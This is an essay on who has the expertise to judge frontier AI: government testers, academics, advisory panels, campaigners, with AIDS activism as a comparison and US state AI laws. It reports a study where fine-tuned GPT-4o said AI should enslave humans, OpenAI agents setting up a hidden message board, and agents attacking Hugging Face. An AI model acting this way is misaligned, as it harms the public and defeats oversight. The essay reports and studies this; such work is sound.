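Many staff at the British institute turned down packages worth millions of dollars to work there, although everyone except senior leaders can earn at most £145,000. The usual argument against relying on government is that anyone good enough to check a frontier model can earn far more by building one. But the institute offers early access to important models and a chance to influence policy, and for some people that is evidently worth a large pay cut. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest before the company's value rose enormously.

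This probably works better for 100 people than it would for 1,000. Some recruits call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. Turnover keeps the institute's knowledge fresh, but testers may be judging the companies they hope to work for next, as one of the audit board's staff did with KPMG. A rule that made testers wait a year before joining a lab would reduce this risk but make hiring harder.

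A better objection is that governments move too slowly. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, told the Times that she worries about how fast the technology moves compared with the governments that have to respond. Yet her institute took only six days to report on Mythos. Governments seem slowest when they have to pass a law, and much faster when a specialist body already has staff and access.

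Government can also do slow work in advance. Before Anthropic and OpenAI announced the weaknesses they had found, NIST, which houses the underfunded AI centre, had already published newer encryption standards to protect against future quantum computers. The weaknesses don't affect these standards, so when the NSA told organisations in December to move to them, it didn't have to explain how the labs' models had found the flaws. Both labs are now hurrying to move their own systems, mostly by the middle of 2027.

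Officials can often act well without knowing every detail. The EU's AI Office could judge that the labs' disclosures were insufficient even if it couldn't train a model itself. It could then compel the companies to answer, which METR can't do. According to the European Commission, developers have also had to notify it since August 2025 when they know their next model will be among the most advanced. That gives officials some warning, even if they can't yet judge the model when it arrives.

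None of this would let an official decide alone whether a model's safeguards are good enough. To make that judgment, a government needs at least a small group of people who could have worked at a lab, as the Food and Drug Administration needed pharmacologists. Evidence from Britain suggests that a government can hire such a group if it pays them more than usual and lets them run their own tests.

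### When officials have power but can't judge

We don't know how well officials understood the models they blocked in June. The NSA may have had good classified reasons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the result as the worst version of licensing, an arbitrary system that acts only after a model is released. Outsiders cannot tell whether such a decision was well founded or panicked. In the earlier worked example, the regulator's test had to be right more than about 71% of the time to do better than banning everything, but nobody can estimate the accuracy of a secret test.

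Secrecy also makes the power easier to misuse. Quartz reported that the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after a dispute over military uses of its models. This doesn't show that officials withdrew the models to punish the company, but an order meant as punishment would have looked much the same. An agency that publishes its criteria and reasons would find it harder to punish a company this way.

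An official who doesn't understand a model may also approve one he should have stopped. The classified test in the June order measures hacking ability, so a model could do poorly on it and still be good at helping someone make a pathogen. The civilian centre tests for biological risks, but it can't block a release, so its staff would have to persuade another agency to act. Officials who can't do their own analysis will tend to accept the lab's, which is the kind of dependence Wagner and Kwak warned about.

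Unpredictable use of government power can also reduce the government's access to information. The NSA learned of the cryptographic weaknesses because the labs chose to report them. If a company expects that reporting a dangerous ability will lead to a sudden ban, with no published rules or clear way to appeal, it has a reason to report less or to avoid looking for such abilities. Congress could require these reports and penalize companies that hide results, but the government would still need people who know enough about frontier models to notice what a company has left out.

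## Academic researchers as rival experts

Many of the people who could notice what a lab has left out work at universities or trained there. Most of the labs' own researchers have the same background, so it is odd to suggest that nobody outside a lab could understand its work. Academics matter in this contest partly because they train the people whom governments, evaluators and labs hire. They can also discover things about a model that its makers missed, which shows that the makers aren't the only people with the relevant knowledge. Academic pharmacologists undermined the American Medical Association's claims about drugs in this way, and dissenting nuclear scientists did the same to the Atomic Energy Commission. But a pharmacologist could buy a drug and test it, whereas an academic studying a frontier model usually needs an account that its maker can close.

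### Four chips and a support ticket

Allen and Taufer report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) that industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI found none from a university. In a survey that year, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computing power. The computing power used to train notable models has been doubling roughly every five months. At that rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold over a five-year doctorate.

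Public money hasn't made up the difference. The US National Science Foundation's total funding held steady in the 2025 financial year, but it made about 20% fewer new grants, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. A pilot of a national AI research resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version, but the centre is still working out how to run it.

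Researchers can do influential work with less computing power. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers on the large models that other AI products build on, and surveyed 229 lead authors. Papers that used more computing power attracted more citations, but the study found no strong link between computing power and whether the authors worked in a university or a company. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title for leading conferences on language processing. But citations measure influence on other researchers, and a much-cited paper about a small model may reveal little about the dangers of a large one. Anthropic made that argument for building large models.

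Labs do give academics some access. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined ten programmes that offer researchers AI models or computing power, six of them run by frontier labs. Nearly all explained who could apply, but six of the ten did not say how long the access would last. Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, also reports winning 25 accounts for a research team. The receiving university required a review even for free AI tools. Lavinda requested one and got an automatic ticket, but nobody had replied 18 days later. This is one case, and the university was responsible for the delay. Even when everything works, an account lets a researcher use a finished model but not see its training data.

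Universities also struggle to keep staff. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) warns that losing them to industry could stunt the training of the next generation of researchers. These departures could gradually make the labs' claim to unique competence more accurate. If the labs hire most of the people able to check their work, fewer outsiders will be able to do so, even if the technology itself isn't too difficult for outsiders to assess.

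### What outsiders have found

Researchers can challenge a safety claim on theoretical grounds without access to the model. Suppose a lab runs a model 1,000 times and it never misbehaves. Anyone who knows elementary statistics can point out that this gives 95% confidence only that the true rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.3%, and only if the tests resemble real use. A model that handled a million such requests a day could still misbehave 3,000 times a day.

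In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), who came mainly from universities and non-profits, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, some of them saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class, so the code alone wasn't the cause.

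OpenAI sold this kind of extra training to ordinary customers, so the team could discover the problem from outside the company. They also found a weaker version of the effect in an open-weight model, which anyone can download, alter and inspect. OpenAI's researchers, who had better access to GPT-4o, later looked inside it and identified a pattern of activity that helped to produce the behaviour.

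For other questions, published documents are enough. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, adapted mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They worked at SaferAI, which isn't a university, but a university could have done the same. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the labs could improve a good deal without inventing anything. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The researchers admit that the scoring involves judgement. A company may also do more or less than its framework promises, and it takes somebody inside the company to find out which.

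Academics can also study whether safety claims are independently tested. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28%, and Navaie coded all the papers alone. Still, universities could do more replication, at least where the model is open. None of these methods would have uncovered the message board that OpenAI's agents set up in 2026, because the evidence was in OpenAI's own systems.

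### Depending on the companies under study

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) asks whether universities can still test companies' claims without depending on those companies. Many AI researchers take money or free computing from the companies, hope to work for them, or already do. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, divided his time between the University of Toronto and Google for a decade. He left Google in 2023 so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Hinton said Google had behaved responsibly, so his departure isn't evidence of censorship. But few researchers are famous enough to give up a job to speak freely.

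The pressure may be worse for people who have not yet been hired. In his talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says that researchers without connections to the top labs fear losing their accounts and hurting their chances of being hired. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, whom Hendrix (2024) introduces in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, argue that "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" seem to limit what mainstream computer science can publish. That is hard to test because nobody can count the papers that people decided not to write. A narrower worry seems better founded. A company can affect the field by choosing which questions to fund, even if it never interferes with the results. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)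 says there is already evidence of an effect on what safety researchers study.

Companies' terms of service can also forbid the research outright. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, the leading companies don't let outsiders bypass their models' safeguards, even to assess national security threats. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) finds that such terms usually get stricter over time and that they stop academics from testing some models for sensitive uses such as police interviews.

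*Testing the Black Box* (2026) describes further obstacles for people who study health chatbots. Websites limit the number of questions and block automated visitors. Researchers can often use the interface for software developers instead, but it may leave out the memory and extra safety features that affect what a patient sees.

The companies have a reason for such rules. To a company, a scientist testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent looks the same as somebody who wants to make one.

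### Legal protection for good-faith research

In March 2024, Longpre and others proposed a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who follow stated conditions, in an open letter that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues say it should protect researchers from both lawsuits and account closures, since a researcher who can't be sued can still be locked out. To claim the protection, researchers would have to show that they had followed the agreed rules. The labs could promise this by contract without waiting for a law.

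By December 2026 researchers had only partial protection:

- **Hacking law.** In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of HackerOne, told CyberScoop for *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Someone who tests whether a model gives racist advice, for example, may not be looking for a security flaw.
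- **Copyright law.** Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works. In 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office, in *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), declined to recommend an exemption for research on AI trustworthiness. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the office thought the section didn't apply to several common techniques anyway. That gives researchers an argument if a company threatens them, but other techniques could still get them into trouble. The office is now considering exemptions for the three years from October 2027, and the first comments are due on December 7, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026).
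- **Voluntary promises.** HackerOne, which runs schemes that reward people for reporting security flaws, launched a safe harbour for AI research on January 20, 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*). Companies that adopt it agree not to sue and to support researchers whom others sue. HackerOne's standard text covers only the adopting company's own systems.

CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside testing. OpenAI selects the members of its testing network. Anthropic asks researchers to coordinate with it before they publish, so that it has time to fix any flaws they find.

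The labs have been more helpful about reporting. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. Many researchers didn't know where to send a report, and reporting a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models meant filling in several forms. With help from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the team built a single form that can go to all the affected companies. The form makes reporting easier, but researchers still need permission to do the test.

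### Where advisers draw the line

Academics usually reach governments through advisory panels. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, studied such panels at the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration in *The Fifth Branch* (1990). She argued that neither letting scientists settle the facts nor increasing political control would be enough for agencies to make good decisions. The science that regulators need is often unfinished, so advisers have to make judgements that mix evidence with policy. Labelling such a judgement "science" rather than "policy" protects it from challenge and makes it harder for officials to overrule.

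In 1985, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to ban daminozide, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, because it might cause cancer. A panel of outside scientists judged the animal studies too weak, and the agency backed down. Deciding how strong the evidence must be is only partly a scientific question, because it also depends on how many cancers people would accept for better-looking apples.

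Jasanoff thought panels worked best when scientists and officials negotiated the boundary between them instead of fixing it in advance. She called the aim "serviceable truth", meaning knowledge that other scientists find acceptable and that supports a reasoned decision without making people at risk wait for certainty.

The International AI Safety Report is the most prominent attempt to summarise the evidence on AI safety for governments, which commissioned it after a summit in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. About 30 countries and several international bodies nominate members of its advisory panel. The report makes no policy recommendations. Its first full edition, in January 2025, described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt useless rules, while those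 that wait for proof may act too late.

Advisers can sensibly leave recommendations to others, but they still have to choose what to cover. The 2025 edition had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The February 2026 edition dropped those sections and concentrated on emerging risks from the most capable systems. A shorter report may well be more useful, but no experiment could show that loss of control belongs in it and bias doesn't. The panel also cannot demand a lab's records, so the quality of its summary is limited by what the labs and their evaluators have disclosed.

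### Who counts as a safety expert?

Leaving out bias relates to an old dispute between researchers in AI ethics and AI safety. Ethics researchers mostly study harms that are already happening, such as unfair hiring software, while safety researchers have concentrated on what more capable systems might do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, use the term "boundary work" for disputes over who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics. These disputes affect who gets funding and whom governments listen to.

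In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied the culture of the AI safety community through its web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), the long-term future and human extinction had merged into one community with its own ways of producing knowledge. A student might join a reading group, take a job at a lab on the community's advice, and then read its forums to learn how to make models safer. Large donations helped the community grow, including some from Sam Bankman-Fried before his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt.

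The study affects how much weight we should give to experts' agreement. If 50 experts read the same books and forums, their shared opinion is weaker evidence than the same opinion from 50 people who reached it separately. But where people got an idea doesn't tell us whether it is true. Hinton and Bengio are evidence against the view that the community explains everything, because both came to fear catastrophe after decades in mainstream academic research.

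In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) make the stronger complaint that speculation about existential risk is bad for the regulation of present harms. Eight months after the journal accepted their article in November 2025, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so at least one kind of loss of control is no longer speculative. The attack was still very far from extinction, and the complaint keeps some force against claims about extinction.

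People in the safety field have responded to critics in different ways. When someone posted the abstract of Ahmed's study on LessWrong, a forum popular in the community, the comments were about how hard it was to read. Others have taken the criticism seriously. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that by building its own institutions, the field escaped academia's baggage but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths. A reader who runs an AI safety programme replied on Transformer that the essay was "sobering" about the lack of independent review, and agreed that the field overemphasises fast progress.

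In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a simple definition on which any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI is AI safety. They argue against reserving the term for work on catastrophes, so a specialist in privacy or bias would count as working on AI safety. This seems right as a rule about who should be included in the discussion, though it can't settle whose advice to follow on a given question. On Collins and Evans's account, that still depends on each expert's own specialism.

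The two groups also have more in common than their arguments suggest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers and found that both sides worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They sorted the papers mainly by venue or author, which may exaggerate the differences. Both groups face the same terms of service, whether they want to test a model for racial bias or see if it will help with a weapon.

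## Public-interest groups and expertise without credentials

Nearly everyone on both sides of the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety has a relevant degree. Many people who campaign for AI laws don't, which makes them easy to dismiss. Some of them still have lay expertise, which is technical knowledge that people gain from experience or by teaching themselves, without formal training, and that specialists can use. Lay expertise differs from public opinion, because millions of people can worry about AI without knowing how anyone tests a model. It also differs from representing the people affected by a decision, because a self-taught expert on chatbots may speak for nobody, and parents may elect a spokesman who knows nothing about the subject.

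The Union of Concerned Scientists could send trained scientists to the nuclear hearings. AIDS activists in the United States mostly had to become experts themselves, and theirs is the best-studied case of lay expertise.

### How AIDS activists got into the room

*Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) traces how these activists came to influence how drugs were tested. Mark Harrington was writing film scripts when he joined the protest group ACT UP in New York. He stayed up one night listing the scientific words he needed to learn, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein, in San Francisco, took home a stack of papers about a foot high and read it about ten times before it made sense. Researchers didn't expect much from a woman with a Mohawk and seven earrings in one ear, but she found they took her concerns fairly seriously once she could discuss the science.

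Knowledge alone probably wouldn't have got them far. Researchers also needed people with AIDS to join their trials and follow the rules, and many patients wouldn't. Some shared their pills so that nobody would get only the placebo, secretly took other drugs, or dropped out. In 1988 Martin Delaney, who ran the treatment group Project Inform, told a meeting of infectious-disease specialists that this happened because trials were the only way to get new drugs. He argued that if patients could get the drugs elsewhere, those who still volunteered would be better research subjects, so wider access would make the data more reliable.

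Activists also helped run trials. The government's infectious-disease institute took more than a year to prepare a test of inhaled pentamidine, which prevents a pneumonia that often killed people with AIDS. Community groups in New York and San Francisco tested it themselves. In 1989 the FDA approved it for this use, the first time the agency had relied entirely on community-based research.

Activists also found allies among government statisticians. Researchers preferred to exclude patients who had abnormal blood tests or were taking other medicines. One New York site screened 150 people for a trial and found only three who qualified. Activists thought these exclusions were unfair, and David Byar, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, thought they were usually hard to justify scientifically because doctors would later give the drug to the same kinds of patients.

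The activists' main ethical claim was that people with a fatal disease should decide for themselves whether to risk an unproven drug. They also objected that trials included too few women, drug users and members of minorities. Researchers found both claims hard to oppose in public.

In October 1988 more than a thousand people protested at the FDA's headquarters. The following year Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS research programme, backed a "parallel track" that would give experimental drugs to patients who couldn't join a trial. The FDA also began approving some AIDS drugs early, while their makers continued to study them. After another large demonstration in 1990, Fauci opened the government trial network's meetings and gave 22 community representatives seats on its committees. The share of new trial participants who were white fell from 82% in 1988 to 56% in 1994, although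 Epstein doesn't credit activists alone for that change.

*AIDS and Objectivity*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, agrees that these conflicts "fundamentally transformed how the FDA operates". Even so, Epstein uses Abbott's term "advisory jurisdiction" for what the activists won. They could influence which trials the government ran and how it ran them, but doctors and officials kept control of the field.

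### Second thoughts about early approval

For early approval, the FDA looked at whether a drug raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, instead of waiting to see whether patients lived longer. In April 1993 the Concorde trial, run by British and French researchers, cast doubt on this measure. In the trial, 877 people who had HIV but no symptoms got AZT immediately, while another 872 were meant to wait until they became ill. CD4 counts rose more in the first group, but after three years 92% of that group were alive, compared with 93% of the second. The groups also became ill at similar rates.

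The trial had weaknesses. In the second group, 282 people started AZT before they had symptoms, which may have hidden some benefit, and the dose was twice what had become standard. But a later trial gave activists a further reason to worry. The FDA had approved a combination of AZT and a drug called ddC in 1992, largely because it raised CD4 counts. In that trial, 39% of patients on the combination became seriously ill or died, compared with 42% on AZT alone and 43% on ddC alone, and the differences were not statistically significant.

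By 1994 some of the activists who had fought for early approval were criticising how it worked. Harrington and others had left ACT UP to form the Treatment Action Group, which feared early approval encouraged companies to make mediocre drugs and neglect follow-up studies. One member, Spencer Cox, complained that patients paid huge amounts, suffered serious side effects and had to take the company's word that the drugs worked. Activists in San Francisco replied that dying people needed options immediately.

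Early approval still seems defensible to me as a policy for a fatal disease with few treatments.

The first protease inhibitor reached patients this way in December 1995, and deaths from AIDS in the United States soon fell steeply as doctors combined such drugs with older ones. By then researchers could also measure the amount of virus in a patient's blood, which was a better guide than the CD4 count. The activists had been right to want speed, but they had put too much confidence in the CD4 count, which made that speed possible. AI laws that rely on test scores could run into the same problem.

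### What AI campaigners have to bargain with

People can learn a good deal about AI on their own from published papers, and anyone can try a public model. But AIDS activists also knew from experience things that researchers needed to know, such as which trials patients would tolerate. Parents who say a chatbot harmed their child have comparable knowledge of how people use these products, though nobody has such knowledge of an unreleased model running inside a lab.

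AI campaigners also have less control over what the labs need. A patient could spoil a trial by secretly taking another drug, but one cancelled subscription hardly affects a company with hundreds of millions of users. Land and electricity for data centres may be the closest equivalent to trial participants. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Senator Bernie Sanders, describes a 2026 bill to stop new AI data centres until there are national safeguards for safety, workers and electricity prices. Opposition to the centres has united Sanders, who is on the left, with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Blocking a data centre can slow a lab down, but it doesn't give local residents a say in how the lab tests its models.

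Scientific allies are easier to find. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have both supported laws that most of the industry opposed. AI campaigners also have a strong ethical claim, though it differs from that of the AIDS activists. The activists wanted permission to take a risk themselves, whereas the campaigners want to stop companies from imposing one on everybody.

That makes it harder to say whom the campaigners represent, a problem even the AIDS activists had. Michelle Roland, a member of ACT UP in San Francisco, later said: "I never represented 'people with AIDS.' I represented activists." The best-known activists were mostly educated white men, and Epstein describes one of them telling a campaigner for alternative treatments to leave the room. Olson notes that some AI safety organisations, such as METR, have close ties to the labs, and that critics distrust them for it.

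### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Economic Security California Action; and Encode Justice, a youth group. In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

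Hinton, Bengio, Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Anthropic asked for changes and then said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Some of the technical objections improved the bill. Critics pointed out that a developer can't switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded, so Wiener limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls. Nobody knew how to prove that a model was safe, and he changed the required standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". He also dropped a proposed regulator and restricted the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

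Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway on September 29, 2024. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This point is reasonable but probably wasn't decisive, since exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. He had also complained that SB 1047 applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model, and SB 53 required much less. In between, he had asked for advice from a group of experts whose three leaders included Li, an opponent of SB 1047.

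Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while several technology trade groups opposed it. An earlier draft would have required outside audits starting in 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement.

New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, went through a similar process in a single year. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it, arguing partly that states shouldn't each write their own rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after the sponsors agreed to bring it close to California's law. The final version kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's and added an office to oversee developers.

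| | SB 1047 (final version) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, as agreed with Hochul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

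Campaigners gave up the ban on dangerous releases in both states. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that most of SB 53's duties cover. But the campaigners won public safety frameworks, incident reports and, in California, protection for employees who report dangers. These measures give outsiders information they previously had to request as a favour, and may make a stricter law easier to write later.

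### Money against the campaigners

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and other backers launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours light national rules over separate state laws, and it chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. Meta set up its own political funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

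Legal costs can also put pressure on a small group. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed the youth group, now called Encode. Encode's general counsel said the company had asked for private messages about SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics.

None of this shows that the industry's objections were wrong, but it means a legislator who writes an AI safety bill can expect a well-funded opponent at the next election. Anthropic's money makes the contest less one-sided but also makes campaigners for AI laws partly dependent on a company those laws would bind.

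### The proposal to ban superintelligence

On September 3, 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would go much further than the state laws. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. MeriTalk reports that the regulator would be a cabinet-level agency. The United States would also seek international agreements, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill has not become law.

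Sanders uses the labs' own admissions to challenge their claim to competence. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that the companies' leaders "publicly acknowledge that they do not fully understand the technology", and he concludes that it is irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. This is a good argument against the idea that the labs' knowledge entitles them to decide. It doesn't show that senators understand the technology any better, but banning it requires less understanding than licensing it.

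Someone would still have to decide what the ban covers. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models already beat most people at many intellectual tasks, so officials might disagree about whether the ban already covers them. The definition also includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which would be even harder to test for. The new agency would need technical experts from its first day, and many of them would probably come from the labs.

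### Whom the public trusts

*Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, which YouGov conducted online in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The figures were 19% for state and local government, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

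An AI company had little reason to invent such a result, and the national margin of error is only 0.6 percentage points. But "independent experts" is a vague and flattering description, and respondents might trust a particular evaluator less if they learned who funded it or who its staff were friends with. Most respondents (71%) wanted government involved in developing and regulating AI, so the low figure for the federal government doesn't mean people want it to stay out. When asked what would best ensure that AI serves humanity, 47% put legal liability for harm among their top three choices and 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives people harmed by a model a new right to sue.

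A later survey measured people's expectations of AI rather than their trust in it. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with US adults and found that 91% of staff and 39% of adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, gives the sample as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, surveyed in August 2026.

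Anthropic's staff may well be closer to the truth about capabilities, since they use new models before the public does, though they also chose to work at a company whose founders expected rapid progress. Among both the staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. So the public's different forecasts don't seem to come from a different understanding of how the economy works.

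### Can campaigners pick the wrong risks?

People without technical knowledge may focus on familiar dangers and miss worse ones. In Anthropic's survey, 64% of Americans worried about job losses, 56% about becoming unable to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation. They worried more about criminals and governments misusing AI than about AI "going rogue", which many people at the labs consider one of the gravest dangers. Most of the survey took place at least seven months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so opinions may have changed.

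Some AIDS activists made a clearer mistake. Members of ACT UP's Women's Caucus in New York attacked a planned trial of AZT in pregnant women as unethical and "bad science", partly because they thought it put fetuses before women. The trial went ahead, and more than a quarter of the babies whose mothers took a placebo became infected with HIV, compared with 8% of those whose mothers took AZT.

The usual reply is that experts can estimate a risk, but the people who bear it should decide whether it is acceptable. This is partly right, but people can't sensibly accept or refuse a risk if they are badly wrong about its size. The argument also suited a dying patient choosing a drug better than it suits AI, where one group's choice exposes everyone else to the risk. Even the patient's choice affected others, because early approval left later patients with weaker evidence about which drugs worked.

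Lay people can also improve the technical work by choosing its questions. Harrington told researchers that they spent their time on how to answer a question and too little of it on whose question it was. Labs and evaluators mostly test models for hacking, weapons and loss of control. A public panel might ask them to study whether students who use a model every day get worse at reasoning without it. That would take proper experiments, and many of the people in Anthropic's survey would presumably like to know the answer.

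Such a panel would sometimes be wrong, as the Women's Caucus was about the AZT trial. The Caucus could object loudly and make researchers defend the design, but it couldn't stop the trial by itself.
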